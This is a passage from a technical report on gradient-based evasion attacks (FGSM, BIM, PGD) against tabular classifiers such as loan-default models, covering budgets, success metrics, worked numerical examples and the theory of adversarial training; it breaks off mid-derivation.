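# Gradient-based evasion attacks on tabular classifiers and what adversarial training achieves

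## Tabular classifiers, evasion attacks and how success is measured

A tabular classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a row of a table to a class. Lenders use such models to predict which borrowers are likely to default, and network operators use them to detect hostile connections. An evasion attack alters a row given to the trained model so that the model assigns it the wrong class. An attacker who can compute the model's gradient knows how a small change in each feature affects the model's error, and therefore whether to increase or decrease that feature. Adversarial training, the main defence, trains the model on rows that an attack has altered.

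Researchers developed most of these methods on images, where every pixel has the same scale and a slightly altered pixel is still valid. A table mixes dollars, percentages, counts and categories, so a "small change" has no meaning until someone chooses the units. Research groups make different choices, and they also count successes differently.

### Rows, scales and encodings

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly typical table of nearly 400,000 loans from the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club, with 28 features. Some features are numbers, such as the loan amount, interest rate and applicant's annual income. Others are categories, such as the purpose of the loan. The model predicts whether the borrower repaid in full or the lender wrote the loan off.

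Neural networks train badly when one column runs into the millions and another stays between 0 and 1, so practitioners rescale the numerical columns first. Two methods dominate:

- Min-max scaling: scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum). The smallest value in the column becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1.
- Standardisation, or z-scoring: scaled value = (value − mean) / standard deviation. The column then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with no fixed ends.

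Categories need different treatment because "rent", "own" and "mortgage" have no natural order. One-hot encoding gives each possible value its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others, so a renter becomes (1, 0, 0). This can greatly widen a table. In the Adult table, a standard test set for predicting whether a person's income exceeds a threshold, 8 categorical features become 99 columns, alongside 6 numerical ones. A single number can encode categories that have an order. For example, Niewzwaag and colleagues mapped Lending Club's loan grades, A1 to G5, to the numbers 1 to 35.

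### Models with and without a useful gradient

Logistic regression, the simplest model that researchers attack, takes a weighted sum of the features and converts it to a probability. A multilayer perceptron stacks several layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear function between them. Tabular transformers represent features as vectors and use attention, a learned weighting of the features against one another. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on four models, which were logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron and two transformers (TabTransformer and FT-Transformer).

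For all of these models, one can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input row, which the attacks need. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class, so it is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The gradient contains one number per feature, the rate at which the loss changes as that feature increases. Training holds the rows fixed and adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, whereas a gradient attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the row to raise it.

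Tree ensembles such as random forests and XGBoost are very common in practice, but they have no useful gradient for an attacker to follow. A decision tree applies a chain of threshold tests (is income above 50,000?) and returns a fixed score at the end of each chain. Raising income from 42,000 to 42,100 usually crosses no threshold, so the output stays the same until a larger change crosses one and the output jumps. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) describes this surface as piecewise constant and shows why even numerical estimates of its slope come out near zero. Attackers can still fool a tree ensemble with a search attack, which tries candidate rows without using gradients, or a transfer attack, which reuses altered rows built against a different model.

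### The attacker and the budget

In the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, evasion happens after deployment, when the attacker modifies the samples a model receives, whereas poisoning corrupts the training stage. A white-box attacker knows the model and can compute its gradients; NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data. Few real loan applicants know this much, but NIST studies the case because it tests a system against the worst-case adversary. A white-box result should therefore be read as a statement about a model whose details have leaked.

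An attacker with no limits could replace a bad application with a good one, so every study needs some cap on the change. Studies usually cap a norm of the change, which measures its overall size. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two common norms. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the old row and the new one, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature. If an attack changes three scaled features by 0.1, −0.05 and 0, the L-infinity norm is 0.1 and the L2 norm is about 0.112.

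The perturbation budget, written epsilon, is the largest norm that the attacker's change may have. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 lets every feature move by 0.1 at once, which on a row of 25 features gives an L2 norm of 0.5. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, used an L2 budget of 0.5, which an attacker could spread over 25 features in this way or use entirely on one. Neither norm suits one-hot columns. Switching a borrower from "rent" to "own" changes two columns by 1 each, for an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of 1.41. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 therefore rules out every change of category, but it permits values such as (0.9, 0.1, 0), which no real borrower could have.

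That last row breaks a validity constraint, a rule that an altered row must obey to describe something that could exist. Such rules can also link features. For example, if a table holds mortgage debt, card debt and their total, an attack that raises one debt must also raise the total.

### What an epsilon of 0.1 allows

An L-infinity budget of 0.1 is a tenth of a column's observed range if the data are min-max scaled, and a tenth of its standard deviation if they are standardised. The descriptive statistics that Niewzwaag and colleagues give for the raw Lending Club table let us convert both to ordinary units.

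| Feature | Observed range | Standard deviation | Change allowed by 0.1, min-max | Change allowed by 0.1, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount ($) | 500 to 40,000 | 8,357 | 3,950 | 836 |
| Interest rate (%) | 5.32 to 30.99 | 4.47 | 2.57 | 0.45 |
| Annual income ($) | 0 to 8,706,582 | 61,638 | 870,658 | 6,164 |
| Debt-to-income ratio (%) | 0 to 9,999 | 18.02 | 999.9 | 1.8 |

For the loan amount, the min-max budget is nearly five times as large as the standardised one. For income it is about 140 times as large, because a single applicant with 8.7 million dollars a year stretches the scale. A min-max budget of 0.1 would let a borrower with the table's median income of 64,000 dollars claim more than 900,000. Niewzwaag and colleagues scaled by minimum and maximum, used an epsilon of 0.1, and let their attacks change income and the debt ratio. But they filtered out implausible values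 before scaling, so their real limits were tighter wherever the filter cut off a long tail. The figures in the table show what happens without such a filter, and why any statement of a budget should include how outliers were treated.

Other studies measure epsilon in different units. Rajhans and Khawarev standardised their features and used an epsilon of up to 0.3, or 0.3 standard deviations. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, set epsilon to 1/30 in a norm they call "standardized" L-infinity. The name is misleading because they divide each change by the feature's range, which is the min-max convention. For the Lending Club loan amount, 0.3 standard deviations is about 2,510 dollars and 1/30 of the range is about 1,320 dollars, so an epsilon nine times as large permits a change less than twice as large. Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran an ordinary PGD attack for comparison, with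 an L-infinity bound of 100.

Whether an attack makes only small changes also depends on the size of its budget. TabAttackBench tested budgets from 0.01 to 1 on min-max scaled features. At a budget of 1, the attacker can move any numeric feature from the bottom of its range to the top, so a high success rate near that budget is weak evidence that subtle manipulation works.

### Counting successes

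Most results are reported using three measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered rows that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of rows that it still classifies correctly after the attack. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified rows that the attack causes the model to misclassify.

When only correctly classified rows count as targets, and rows that were wrong from the start stay wrong, any two of these fix the third:

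attack success rate = 1 − (robust accuracy / clean accuracy)

A hypothetical model with a clean accuracy of 90% and a robust accuracy of 45% classifies 90 of 100 rows correctly before the attack and 45 after it. The attack flipped 45 of the 90 correctly classified rows, so its success rate is 1 − 45/90, or 50%.

Ben-Tov and colleagues instead divide the number of misclassified rows by the size of the whole test set, as does the formula in TabAttackBench. The 10 rows that the invented model already had wrong now count as successes, and the rate rises from 50% to 55%. The gap is much larger with a weak model. The logistic regression in TabAttackBench classified 63.7% of the rows correctly on Higgs, a particle-physics table, so the formula gives a success rate of 36.3% at an epsilon of zero, where the attack changes nothing. If a paper gives clean accuracy, readers can subtract the reported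 rate from 1 to get robust accuracy, then apply the conversion above.

Robust accuracy also has two meanings. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, define it as the share of altered rows that the model classifies correctly, and note that it equals 1 minus the success rate only if the attacker started from correctly classified rows. For the invented model, this definition gives 50% and the whole-table definition gives 45%.

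Some attackers care about only one class. People who forge applications, for example, want them accepted. Simonetto and colleagues therefore attacked only rows from the class that matters in each table (phishing addresses, rejected loans, botnet traffic, patients who did not survive), and only those that the model already classified correctly. They also counted an attack as failed if the altered row broke a validity constraint. The choice of rows can greatly change the reported success rate. Suppose the invented model's 100 rows are 80 good loans, of which it gets 75 right, and 20 bad ones, of which it gets 15 right. An attacker who gets the model to classify all 15 of those bad loans as good has a success rate of 100% within that class. Robust accuracy over the whole table is still 75%, and applying the conversion to the whole table gives a success rate of only 17%.

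Accuracy is also a crude measure when the classes are imbalanced. Around four in five of the Lending Club loans were repaid, so a model that approved everybody would be about 80% accurate. Niewzwaag and colleagues therefore rank their models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen bad one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. No formula converts ROC AUC into a success rate. Rajhans and Khawarev use a "Robustness Index", which averages accuracy over all budgets from zero to the maximum, and they warn that two scores are comparable only if the maximum was the same.

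Terms for measuring attack success are not yet standardized. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) write in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that no universal robustness metric exists. They use "attack success rate" only for targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong class. They call the relative loss of accuracy "attack deterioration", and this quantity is close to what the conversion above measures.

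### A short history

Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) traces work on them to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear spam filter. Gradient-based attacks followed in 2013, when Biggio, Corona and colleagues published *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (posted openly in 2017), which used gradients to get malicious PDF files past several widely used kinds of classifier. Also in 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that deep image networks had the same weakness and coined the term "adversarial examples". The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, was introduced in 2014, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, followed in 2017.

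Research on attacks against tabular models began later than research on images. In early 2025, Dyrmishi and colleagues published the first systematic review of these attacks, which covered 53 papers and 61 distinct attacks. The earliest, from 2018, targeted network intrusion detectors. LowProFool, in 2019, was the first to treat tabular data as a general problem, and it steers its changes towards the features a human checker would care about least. Publications peaked in 2021 and then levelled off. By comparison, Simonetto and colleagues put the literature on adversarial examples of every kind at more than 10,000 publications since 2014. This somewhat overstates the gap, because Dyrmishi and colleagues counted only papers that propose a new attack and left out those that mainly study defences or rerun existing methods.

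Cybersecurity accounts for 19 of the 53 papers and finance for 5. Of the 61 attacks, 32 are black-box, meaning the attacker sees only the model's outputs, and 23 are white-box. Nineteen attacks are gradient-based, and 13 of those are image attacks adapted to tables.

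## Theory of the attacks: FGSM and PGD worked through on small models

An attacker with a fixed perturbation budget looks for the permitted change that raises the model's loss the most. If the model is linear, one gradient is enough to find that change exactly. No efficient method always finds it for a nonlinear model, so attacks increase the loss in small steps and sometimes fail to find the most damaging change.

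### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Call the row x, its true class y, the loss L and the attacker's change δ. Under an L-infinity budget the attacker's problem is:

maximise L(x + δ, y), with every feature's change δᵢ between −ε and +ε

The permitted rows form a box centred on x, with sides of length 2ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the problem easy by replacing the loss with its first-order expansion, the straight-line approximation at x:

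L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here gᵢ is the gradient's entry for feature i. The attacker cannot change L(x, y), so only the sum matters. Each feature appears in one term and has its own limit, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best change is +ε, and if it is negative, the best change is −ε. The result is the fast gradient sign method:

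δ = ε · sign(g)

To first order, the FGSM step raises the loss by ε times the L1 norm of the gradient g, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. FGSM moves features with shallow slopes as far as those with steep slopes, so it alters nearly every column of a table. Under an L2 budget, the corresponding step is ε · g / ‖g‖₂, which changes the steepest features most.

For a linear model the approximation costs nothing. Suppose the score is z = w·x + b, with weights w and bias b. For any permitted change,

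|w·δ| ≤ |w₁||δ₁| + … + |wₙ||δₙ| ≤ ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

so no attacker can move the score by more than ε times the L1 norm of the weights. A change of ε in every feature, with each sign chosen to push the score the same way, moves it by exactly that much. Logistic regression converts the score to a probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and for a row of the positive class its loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which always rises as the score falls. The gradient of that loss is −(1 − p)w. Since 1 − p is positive, its signs are the opposite of the weights' signs, and FGSM takes the row to the lowest score in the box.

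If validity constraints are ignored, this makes FGSM a complete test for logistic regression. When it fails at some ε, no row in the box would succeed, so the robust accuracy it gives is exact. On any other model, a failed attack does not rule out a successful one elsewhere in the box.

### A loan application

A hypothetical lender predicts default from three min-max scaled features. Income runs from 0 to 100,000 dollars, debt from 0 to 50,000 dollars, and tenure in the current job from 0 to 20 years. The linear score has weights of −4 for income, 5 for debt and −2 for tenure, and a bias of 1.5. The lender rejects anyone with a positive score, which means a predicted probability of default above one half.

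An applicant who would in fact default has a scaled income of 0.60, debt of 0.45 and tenure of 0.40. The score is

1.5 − 4(0.60) + 5(0.45) − 2(0.40) = 0.55

which gives a default probability of 0.63, and the lender rejects the application. The loss is 0.456 and its gradient is (1.46, −1.83, 0.73). FGSM keeps only the signs: raise income, lower debt, raise tenure. The L1 norm of the weights is 4 + 5 + 2 = 11, so each 0.01 of budget lowers the score by 0.11, and the decision flips once ε exceeds 0.55 / 11 = 0.05.

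| | Original row | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | FGSM, ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.60 ($60,000) | 0.63 ($63,000) | 0.66 ($66,000) |
| Debt | 0.45 ($22,500) | 0.42 ($21,000) | 0.39 ($19,500) |
| Tenure | 0.40 (8 years) | 0.43 (8.6 years) | 0.46 (9.2 years) |
| Score | 0.55 | 0.22 | −0.11 |
| Probability of default | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Decision | Reject | Reject | Accept |

A budget of 0.06 therefore amounts to 6,000 dollars more income, 3,000 dollars less debt and about 14 more months in the job. No single change would have been enough. The income change alone lowers the score by only 0.24.

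The first-order expansion predicts a loss of 0.697 at ε = 0.06, and the true loss is 0.750. The prediction is slightly low because the logistic loss curves upwards as the score falls. The direction of the perturbation is still exactly right because the loss depends on the features only through a linear score.

The direction of a perturbation matters more than its size. Moving each of the three features up or down by 0.06 gives eight possible perturbations, and only the one FGSM produces flips the decision. The next most effective raises income, lowers debt and shortens tenure, but it reduces the score by 0.42, less than the 0.55 needed to flip the decision. According to lecture notes from MIT, experiments on real networks show the same contrast, with random noise fooling them only a small fraction of the time.

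FGSM can move a linear model's score further when the table has more features, even though no single feature changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the score moves by εmn, where n is the number of weights and m is their average magnitude. At an ε of 0.25, the error rate of their logistic regression for telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. Adding columns does not always make a model more vulnerable, though, because the fitted model may give each column a smaller weight.

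### When a feature cannot move

Suppose the lender checks tenure with the employer, so the applicant cannot alter it. Only the weights of income and debt now count, and they sum to 9. The threshold budget rises to 0.55 / 9 ≈ 0.061. A budget of 0.06, which succeeded before, now leaves a score of 0.01 and a default probability of 0.5025, so the lender rejects the loan.

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* proves the general rule. (*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) is mainly a study of image classifiers, but its proof covers any linear model.) The smallest change that takes a linear model to its decision boundary has size

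|score| / (dual norm of the movable weights)

The dual norm depends on how the study measures the budget. It is the L1 norm for an L-infinity budget, as in the loan example, and the L2 norm for an L2 budget. The L2 norm of the three loan weights is 6.71, so the L2 threshold is 0.082. The attack at that threshold changes each feature in proportion to its weight, raising income by 0.049, lowering debt by 0.061 and raising tenure by 0.024.

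The same work shows that an attacker who can move only d of n features, chosen at random, can on average shift the score by d/n of the full amount under an L-infinity budget. In the loan model, the movable weights sum to 7 if income is fixed, 6 if debt is fixed and 9 if tenure is fixed, and the average of these is two thirds of 11. Controlling half the columns therefore shifts the score, on average, about as much as controlling all of them with half the budget. In practice, the fixed columns of a table are rarely a random sample. If the lender can verify the features it weights most heavily, the attacker loses more than the average suggests.

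### Many steps: BIM and PGD

On a curved model the gradient changes as the row moves, so a direction computed at the original row may be wrong further out. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which addresses this by taking a short step, computing the gradient again and repeating. In the pseudocode below, α is the step size, T is the number of steps, and clip(a, low, high) replaces any value outside the limits with the nearest limit.

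```
FGSM(x, y, ε)
    g ← gradient of L at x
    return clip(x + ε · sign(g), 0, 1)

BIM(x, y, ε, α, T)
    a ← x
    repeat T times:
        g ← gradient of L at a
        a ← a + α · sign(g)
        a ← clip(a, x − ε, x + ε)
        a ← clip(a, 0, 1)
    return a
```

The first clipping line of BIM is the projection. Under an L-infinity budget, if a step takes the row outside the allowed box, the projection returns it to the nearest point of the box by clipping each feature separately. Under an L2 budget, if the whole change is longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε. The second clipping line keeps min-max scaled features inside their observed range.

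*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats the procedure as projected gradient descent, a standard method of constrained optimisation, and starts it from random points in the box. The attack is called descent because climbing the loss is the same as descending the negative loss. The version below, with restarts, follows *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks* (Scholten, 2026).

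```
PGD(x, y, ε, α, T, R)
    best ← x
    repeat R times:
        a ← x + a random change, each feature uniform between −ε and ε
        a ← clip(a, 0, 1)
        repeat T times:
            g ← gradient of L at a
            a ← a + α · sign(g)
            a ← clip(a, x − ε, x + ε)
            a ← clip(a, 0, 1)
        if L(a, y) > L(best, y): best ← a
    return best
```

Papers differ in which attack they call "PGD". TabAttackBench (He and colleagues) reserves the name for the attack with a random start. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an attack that begins at the original input, which this report calls BIM. Anyone comparing "PGD" results should therefore first check where each attack started.

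### A model on which one step fails

Consider a model with two standardised features, u and v, whose margin for the true class is

margin = 0.1 + 2uv

The model is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. A product like this appears when the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, a large transfer is ordinary for a large account but odd for a small one. The row is (0.1, 0.1), so the margin is 0.12. The budget is 0.3, so the box of allowed inputs runs from −0.2 to 0.4 in each feature.

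The margin's gradient is (2v, 2u), or (0.2, 0.2) at the row. To lower the margin, FGSM subtracts 0.3 from both features, giving (−0.2, −0.2). The first-order expansion predicts that this will reduce the margin by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, to zero. But the product of two negative numbers is positive, so the margin actually rises from 0.12 to 0.1 + 2(0.04) = 0.18, making the model more confident in the right answer.

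This box does contain adversarial rows. The margin is 0.1 − 0.16 = −0.06 at the corner (0.4, −0.2), and it is the same at (−0.2, 0.4). An adversarial row exists for every budget above about 0.245, but FGSM finds none at any budget because it moves both features by the same amount. It therefore stays on the diagonal u = v, where the margin is 0.1 + 2u² and never falls below 0.1.

Smaller steps from the same row do not help. With a step size of 0.1, BIM moves from (0.1, 0.1) to (0, 0) and stops there, because both entries of the gradient are zero. With a step size of 0.08, it moves to (0.02, 0.02), then keeps alternating between (−0.06, −0.06) and (0.02, 0.02). This is a small example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients do not lead the attack to adversarial rows that exist.

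A random start gets off the diagonal. Suppose PGD begins at (0.2, −0.05) with a step size of 0.1:

| | u | v | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| After step 1 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.01 |
| After step 2 | 0.40 | −0.20 (trimmed from −0.25) | −0.06 |

At the start the gradient is (−0.1, 0.4), so the attack raises u and lowers v. Each step makes the product more negative. The second step would take v outside the box, so the projection brings it back to the edge, and the classifier now misclassifies the row.

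Some random starts still fail. With this step size, the attack oscillates across the centre if both features cross zero on the same step, as happens from (0.35, 0.32). Such starts make up one sixth of the box, and the rest reach an adversarial row within six steps. The chance that three independent starts all fail is therefore 1 in 216. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained for robustness.

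Doldo and colleagues found that repeating loops are common when PGD attacks real image classifiers. With a fixed step size, each point depends only on the previous one, so an attack that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same route forever. Their version of PGD stops as soon as this happens and reports exactly the same robust accuracy as the full run. All the loops they saw were on the surface of the box, whereas the one in the example is in its interior. They suspect their loops were on the surface because nearly all of a high-dimensional box's volume lies close to it. That explanation is weaker for a table with few features. With 5 features, only 41% of the volume is within the outer tenth of the budget, compared with practically all of it for an image with thousands of pixel values.

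### Why total step length matters

PGD can move each feature by at most the step size times the number of steps. The box is 2ε wide, and a random start can put a feature anywhere in it, including at the edge opposite the one where the loss is highest. With T steps of size ε/T, the attack can move each feature by at most ε, which is only half the width of the box.

For the loan model at ε = 0.06, the worst possible start for PGD is the corner opposite the one FGSM reaches, with an income of 0.54, debt of 0.51, tenure of 0.34 and a score of 1.21. Ten steps of 0.006 in the right direction move each feature by 0.06, which only returns the row to its original values and its original score of 0.55.

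Other starts do better, but on a linear model one run of this PGD still has, on average, only three quarters of the effect of FGSM. Each feature has an even chance of starting on the helpful side of its original value, in which case it reaches the best edge. Otherwise it ends between its original value and that edge, halfway on average, so the expected movement is 0.75ε. For the loan, the average fall is 0.495, but flipping the decision takes 0.55. One run flips it from only about 40% of random starts, while FGSM flips it every time with a single gradient. Five restarts would raise PGD's chance to about 92%.

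If the total length is λε, with λ between 0 and 2, the same reasoning shows that the average effect on a linear model is 1 − (2 − λ)²/4 of the maximum. At λ = 2, the attack can reach the best edge from any starting point. The table applies the formula to settings from several studies, including the evaluation attack in *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020).

| Study and budget | Start | Steps × step size | Total length | Average effect of one run on a linear model |
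|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, tables, any ε | Random | 10 × ε/10 | 1ε | 75% |
| Scholten, tables, any ε | Random | 5 × 2ε/5 | 2ε | 100% |
| Kurakin and colleagues, images, ε = 16 | Original input | 20 × 1 | 1.25ε | 100% |
| Mądry and colleagues, images, ε = 0.3 | Random | 40 × 0.01 | 1.33ε | 89% |
| Mądry and colleagues, images, ε = 8 | Random | 7 × 2 | 1.75ε | 98% |
| Wong and colleagues, images, ε = 8/255 | Random | 50 × 2/255 | 12.5ε | 100% |

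The first row matters most for tabular research. He and colleagues gave BIM and PGD the same step size, ε/10. On logistic regression, BIM starts at the original data point and reaches the same corner as FGSM, while PGD starts at a random point and usually falls short of that corner. If PGD has a lower success rate than FGSM or BIM in such a comparison, the step rule is the first possible cause to check, before the data or the model.

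Other researchers have found the same effect. Wong and colleagues observed that one step of size ε from a random start may not reach the boundary of the box. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proves that adding a random start to FGSM lowers the expected size of the final change. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* reports that PGD stayed well inside its budget at some standard step sizes, so the attack was weaker than its stated ε implied.

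A total length of 2ε is enough only if each feature keeps moving in the same direction. On a curved model, the gradient's signs can reverse along the way, so some steps undo earlier ones. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* bases its step size on the extreme case, in which the steps behave like a random walk and the distance covered grows only with the square root of the number of steps, T. The step size is therefore proportional to ε/√T, which shrinks more slowly than ε/T as T grows. At 100 steps, ε/√T is ten times as large as ε/T.

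Long steps, however, can jump over a narrow adversarial region or keep a row bouncing around a peak. Auto-PGD, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), is designed to combine the benefits of long and short steps. It starts with a step of 2ε, wide enough to cross the box at once. At set checkpoints it halves the step if, for example, fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, and then resumes from the best point so far. This removes the need to choose a step size by hand, though Doldo and colleagues found that it often did no better than PGD with a fixed step, and sometimes did worse. It also would not help an attack that starts at (0.1, 0.1) in the two-feature example, because every gradient along the route points along the diagonal.

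### What the extra steps cost

FGSM needs one gradient per row, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. PGD with T steps and R restarts needs T × R gradients per row, so Scholten's setting of five steps and five restarts should take 25 times as much computation. The measured ratio was about 16.5, which Scholten attributes to fixed overheads that each FGSM call incurs in full and PGD spreads over many steps.

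Even 25 gradients take little compute for a multilayer perceptron with a few dozen inputs. They take much more for Scholten's target, TabPFN, a transformer pre-trained on synthetic tables. TabPFN processes the whole training table each time it makes a prediction. Timing both attacks on a table of only 60 rows, at six widths with three repeats each, took about 144 minutes.

The benefit of computing more gradients depends on the model. Mądry and colleagues attacked a small image classifier with standard training, and its accuracy was 27.5% under FGSM, 1.2% under 7-step PGD and 0.8% under 20-step PGD. Nearly all the gain came within the first seven steps. For an adversarially trained digit classifier, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40-step PGD and 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. The last attack used 2,000 gradients per image and found errors that the shorter attacks had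 missed.

Doldo and colleagues report a similar split. The attack needed a median of only three steps to make an undefended image network err, but the usual advice for evaluating defences is to run at least 1,000, because a few inputs require that many. Much of this computation is avoidable. The standard PGD implementations in three widely used attack libraries do not check during the run whether the attack has already succeeded, so they run the full number of steps on every input. Stopping as soon as the attack succeeded or returned to an earlier point cut the work by up to 96%, depending on the model.

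### How curved are real tabular models?

The two small models are extremes. On the loan model FGSM is perfect, and on the product model it is useless. Where a real model falls between them depends on how much its gradient changes within the box. For a smooth margin with gradient g and a matrix H of second derivatives, a second-order expansion shows that FGSM is sure to lower the margin if

ε < 2‖g‖₁ / (sum of the absolute entries of H)

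For the product model, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.2, and FGSM lowers the margin for every budget below 0.2 and raises it for every budget above. For models that are not quadratic, H must bound the curvature along the whole step. A linear model has no curvature, so the condition places no limit on ε. The condition ensures only that the margin falls, not that the class flips or that FGSM finds the worst row in the box.

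Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close to linear in practice because designers choose nearly linear components, which are easy to train. Two papers give this view some theoretical support. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step is enough to find an adversarial example on most two-layer networks with random weights, which are nearly linear over large regions. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result that also covers deeper networks. Both results are for untrained networks, and training could make the model less linear where the data lie.

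The evidence for the linear explanation from trained networks is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an image to its FGSM version through piecewise-linear networks. The line crossed many linear pieces, more than lines in random directions did, and the paper concludes that this contradicts the linear explanation. That conclusion seems too strong, because the number of pieces shows how often the slope changes but not by how much. A curve made of a hundred short segments can still be almost straight. Mądry and colleagues found that at small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to end up close to where PGD does.

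PGD handles curvature better, but its guarantees are also limited. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that PGD ends near a local optimum on the boundary of the allowed region, provided that the network is very wide and the budget and steps are small. A local optimum is a point that no small move improves, and a much better one may exist elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues looked for such points by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better than PGD. They also acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. In the product model, a sixth of starts end at a far lower loss than the rest, so tight clustering cannot be assumed for a new model.

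There are two reasons to expect curvature to matter more on tables than on images. First, tabular budgets are often larger, and a straight-line approximation gets worse with distance. A common budget for colour images is 8/255, about 3% of a pixel's range, while tabular studies often allow 10% of a feature's range and sometimes all of it. Second, Scholten found that TabPFN resisted FGSM better than linear models did on synthetic tables but largely lost that advantage under PGD, which suggests that its loss surface is curved enough to make a single step unreliable. None of these works measures the curvature of a trained tabular model directly. A simple check would be to compute the gradient at the original row and at several other points across the box, and count the features whose gradient changes sign.

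## Theory of the defence: what adversarial training optimises

Standard training chooses weights that make the average loss small on the rows as they are. Adversarial training chooses weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has altered each row in the most damaging way the budget permits. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a maximum inside a minimum:

minimise over θ the average over rows of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

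Here θ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the previous section, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in 1939.

Solving the inner maximisation exactly would give a guarantee for individual rows. In a two-class problem, the cross-entropy loss is below ln 2 (about 0.693) exactly when the model gives the true class a probability above one half. If the inner maximum for a row is below ln 2, no permitted change to that row can flip the decision. In practice, an attack such as PGD estimates the inner maximum, and its estimate may be too low but never too high.

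### The training loop

```
AdversarialTraining(data, ε, α, T, epochs, rate)
    θ ← random weights
    repeat for each epoch:
        for each batch of rows x with classes y:
            a ← PGD(x, y, ε, α, T, 1) against the current θ
            loss ← average of L(θ, a, y)
            θ ← θ − rate · (gradient of loss with respect to θ)
    return θ
```

Each training step attacks the batch, computes the loss on the altered rows with their original labels, and updates the weights. The next step computes its attack against the updated weights, so the altered rows always target the current model. Mądry and colleagues used no restarts in training because each row already gets a new random start in every epoch. They trained only on altered rows, while Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to altered and unaltered rows.

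Each update reduces the loss on the current worst row, but changing the weights may make a different row the worst, so this loop does not obviously lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem shows that the update still moves the weights in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for most neural networks under PGD. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on attacked examples fell steadily during training.

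Altering the rows at random does not have the same effect. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier had an error rate of 89.4% under FGSM. Adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%, while training on digits with every pixel randomly moved up or down by ε reduced it only to 86.2%.

The attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training. With T steps, each batch needs T gradients for the attack and one for the weights, so ten-step PGD training takes about 11 times as many gradient computations as standard training, and FGSM training takes twice as many. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reduces this work by taking both gradients from the same backward pass. It trains on each batch several times in a row and cuts the number of epochs to match. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) timed whole training runs on a standard image set at 1,996 seconds for FGSM training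 and 6,954 seconds for PGD training.

### The exact worst-case loss for logistic regression

For logistic regression, the inner maximum has a formula. Write the two classes as y = +1 and y = −1, and define the margin as m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the model is right. The ordinary loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). As the previous section showed, the worst attack within an L-infinity budget lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case loss is

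ln(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖₁))

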